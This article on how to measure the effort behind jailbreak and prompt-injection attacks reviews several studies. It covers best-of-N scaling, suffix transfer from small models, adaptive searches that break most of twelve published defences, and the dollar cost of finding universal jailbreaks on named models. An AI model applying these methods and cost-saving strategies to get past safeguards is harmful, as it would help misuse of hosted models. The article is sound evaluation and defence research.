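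Safety training can also make a model harder to break with one attack and easier to break with another. PAIR needed 44.8 TFLOPs to break a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, up from 31.3 for the ordinary version, and templates also needed slightly more. But GCG's success rate rose from 36% of requests on the ordinary version to 67% on the one with extra training. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the extra training used attacks in natural language, which GCG's suffixes don't resemble.

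The effort needed for a template attack on that safety-trained model varied about fivefold between types of harm. The extra training helped a lot against harassment requests, but templates extracted answers about cybercrime and illegal activities more efficiently than before. An average over all requests can therefore overstate the protection against the misuse an evaluator most cares about.

An attacker can also search for a suffix on a small open model and then use it on a larger one. The computation needed for the search depends on the size of the small model, not the target. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, suffixes found this way jailbroke Qwen3-8B on 15% of requests, and further searching hardly raised that figure. The saving in computation is unclear because they are inconsistent about which model they searched on. In their results they name Qwen2.5-0.5B, on which each search step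 would take about one-sixteenth of the computation needed on the target. In their description of the set-up they name an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, which would save nothing.

A limit on queries to the target hardly restricts an attacker who searches for attacks on other models, so an effort budget should also specify which other models the attacker may use.

### Why "2% success" needs a number of tries

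Suppose that an attack succeeds on 2% of single attempts. If every request has a 2% chance each time, and the tries are independent, the share broken after N tries is

1 − 0.98^N,

which passes 50% after 35 tries and reaches 87% after 100. But if 2% of requests always succeed and the others never do, the share is still 2% after 100 tries. A single-attempt rate can't distinguish these cases.

Real models fall in between. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sent 159 harmful requests with small random changes, such as altered capitals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 plain requests (0.6%) when asked once. The rate was 41% with 100 varied tries per request and 78% with 10,000. If all requests had been equally hard, the rate would have risen from 41% after 100 tries to more than 99% after 1,000.

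Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate. A line through the two Claude figures gives b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves −log(ASR), and the predicted rate at 1,000 tries is about 62%. Across their models, they used the first 1,000 tries to forecast the success rate after up to 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were too low for the models that broke most often.

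Such a curve can arise even if each request has a fixed chance of success on each try. Easy requests succeed early, and after that the average depends on the hard ones, which take far longer. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines this effect for both jailbreaks and mathematical problems. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, and suggests that an apparent speed-up at large N could come from the limited number of requests in the test sets. It seems reasonable to forecast results for ten times as many tries, but not for a thousand times as many.

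The tries also have to differ. In Hughes and colleagues' study, 500 varied tries per request jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 68% of requests, about 3.5 times as many as repeating the plain request 500 times. If a model gives the same refusal a hundred times, the evaluator has in effect made one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting the number of distinct answers as a share of N.

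Repetition also magnifies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, will flag 87% of requests at least once within 100 tries, even if the model never says anything harmful. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by checking every flagged answer by hand. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeating unchanged requests gave a success rate of 100% when the test only looked for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model judged the answers and about 42% in an informal manual review.

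A prompt that succeeds after many tries may not work reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. An attacker who needs just one answer can accept that rate, but a prompt meant for others to use has to work more often.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a single score that combines success and effort by subtracting 0.2 × (steps used / steps allowed)² from each success. A successful attack that uses every allowed step still scores 0.8 out of 1, so the score barely separates quick attacks from slow ones. Readers learn more from the success rates after several different numbers of tries.

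### Twelve defences tested again

Some defences have looked much stronger than they were because they were tested with too little attacker effort. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but had mostly tested with fixed collections of known attacks, or general-purpose searches with little computation. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and put far more effort into them. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

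Eight of the 12 faced an automated search on AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an assistant reads messages and uses tools. The attacker controlled some of the text that the assistant read and had at most 800 queries per scenario. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, for seven defences that can be added to any model:

| Defence | Success of a fixed, known attack | Success of the adapted search | Median queries to first success |
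|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's task) | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 |

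Spotlighting cost the attacker one extra query at the median. PIGuard did best, but with it the assistant completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. (The medians leave out scenarios in which the search failed, so they understate the effort needed against the better defences.)

A fixed attack can make even an undefended model look safe. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted the known attack every time, but the adapted search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Stopping the adapted search after ten queries would have been almost as misleading, because even on undefended Gemini, at least half the successes took 13 queries or more.

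Success also depended on what the attacker knew. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew fully how it worked. For the detectors, the search also had access to the detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not have. The 800 queries don't include the computation used by the strong language model that wrote the attacks.

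Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model, yet the participants produced 69 successful attacks. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search tried, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison isn't quite fair, because many people tried each scenario and the search had one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%. Nasr and colleagues also point out that an "attempt" by a person, who may think for an hour, has little in common with an attempt by a program.

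They don't treat a modest cost as security. If a rented group of graphics processors can break a defence in a day, they say, it offers nothing like the protection of cryptography. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that a defender should aim to raise the attacker's costs until breaking the model isn't worthwhile. Both seem right about different claims. A researcher who proposes a defence should let the attacker use as many queries and as much computation as they like, because otherwise a defence that only makes attacks inconvenient can look strong. A company that hosts a model can reasonably rely on an attack needing several hundred queries if it would notice the first fifty. That requirement gives very little protection if the company doesn't monitor queries or the attacker runs the model at home.

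### What an outside evaluator charges

Outside evaluators have begun to state the attacker's effort in dollars. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four companies' flagship models for the research organisation FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that each work on at least 75% of the test requests in one of five domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They generated 1,000 candidates by randomly combining 67 known techniques, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations.

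| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

They also estimate what an attacker would pay to find just one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works.

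The estimate also allows for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick aren't ten separate weaknesses. It assumes that the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on about a hundred. For Grok 4.5, the estimated cost is between $102 and $206 in the four domains where testing found a weakness. An attacker who skips the eight-request screening pays five to seven times as much for the same result.

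Expert skill made a larger difference than money. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 2%. The dollar figures exclude the expert's time and the cost of building the software, and Timm and colleagues say their prices assume an attacker who already has their tools.

Where Timm and colleagues found nothing, they report a lower bound of $14,200 per domain, with 95% confidence. The bound is the same in all these cases, including Grok 4.5 on biology, so it can't be used to rank the models or domains. It also covers only random search through this collection of techniques. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which they expect to work better against the most robust models. Such attacks broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Claude Fable 5 and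 GPT-5.6 Sol were clearly harder to break with common techniques, but the true cost of breaking them could be above or below $14,200.

The success test is stricter than most. An answer has to comply, stay on the subject and contain enough of the harmful content that a checklist specifies. Compared with human labels, the automatic judges counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

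### Two claims compared

Suppose that one developer reports a 2% attack success rate and another reports 40%. The first model sounds twenty times safer. These invented details show how that could be wrong:

| | Claim A: 2% | Claim B: 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Sees the answers; knows nothing about the defence | Sees the answers; has a full description of the defence |
| Attempts | One per request | Up to 100 per request, 70 on average |
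| Computation | 4 TFLOPs per request | 770 TFLOPs per request on average |
| Allowed inputs | Published jailbreak prompts, unchanged | Any single message of up to 2,000 tokens |
| Test for success | The answer contains no refusal phrase | Two people agree that the answer fulfils the request |

Both targets have 8 billion parameters and give 250-token answers, so each answer takes 4 TFLOPs by the formula above. Claim B's attacker also runs a 7-billion-parameter model that processes 500 tokens per attempt, which adds 7 TFLOPs. Its seventy attempts, at 11 TFLOPs each, take 770 TFLOPs in total.

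*TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the success rate to get the effort needed for one successful jailbreak. This is 1 / 0.02 = 50 queries for Claim A and 70 / 0.4 = 175 queries for Claim B, or 200 trillion and 1,925 trillion FLOPs. So the model with the 40% success rate takes 3.5 times as many queries and nearly ten times as many FLOPs to jailbreak.

That still doesn't prove that model B is safer. Claim A's figure of 50 queries applies to an attacker who accepts *any* harmful answer and tries a different request after each failure. Someone who wants one particular answer might need 35 tries or might never get it, depending on how the 2% is spread across requests. Searching for refusal phrases may also have counted some harmless answers as successes, and a few changes to the published prompts might raise the rate sharply. Claim A is therefore weak evidence, and a fair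 comparison would run Claim B's test on both models and publish the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 tries.

Both developers should also publish the result for the same model without the defence. *TRACE* divides the effort needed to break the defended model by the effort needed to break the undefended one. In Nasr and colleagues' results, the median number of queries needed for a successful attack was 14 with Spotlighting and 13 without it, so a reader given only the first figure could not tell how little the defence added.

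An evaluation can limit both the attacker's effort and the input. Boreiko and colleagues, for example, report total FLOPs alongside their perplexity limit. Claim B's 2,000-token maximum also limits the input, and without it readers couldn't tell whether the test included very long prompts.

### Falling prices and shared prompts

One objection is that effort is a poor measure because it changes over time. A budget of 8/255 means the same now as it did in 2017, but better attacks can reduce the effort needed to break the same model. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 tries per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random changes alone, but 274 when they added a long series of examples before the request. Attackers also use language models to write their prompts, and those models keep improving.

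Sharing is a bigger problem because a universal jailbreak that costs $278 to find costs 28 cents per person if a thousand people use it, and none of them needs any skill. The work factor then measures only the first attacker's effort. Estimates of attack effort should therefore list the effort to find an attack separately from the effort to reuse it, and include how reliably the finished prompt works.

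Sharing jailbreaks also helps the defender, because a provider can read public prompts too. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, since providers block the ones that circulate widely, so they rebuilt the underlying techniques in new forms. Attackers therefore have to keep reworking jailbreaks, though this takes much less effort than discovering them did. Blocking helps only with hosted models, because the provider can't patch a copy that someone has already downloaded.

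Jailbreaking can also get harder from one model to the next. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, although the newer model was no more resistant in the other four domains. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to companies that have spent more than a year improving several layers of defence.

Because of this objection, a work factor should not be treated as a permanent property of a model, but a dated measurement is still useful. It should be published with the exact model version and the raw numbers of queries and tokens, so that later readers can at least recalculate the price. Better attacks require a new test, and Timm and colleagues plan to repeat theirs as companies release new models.
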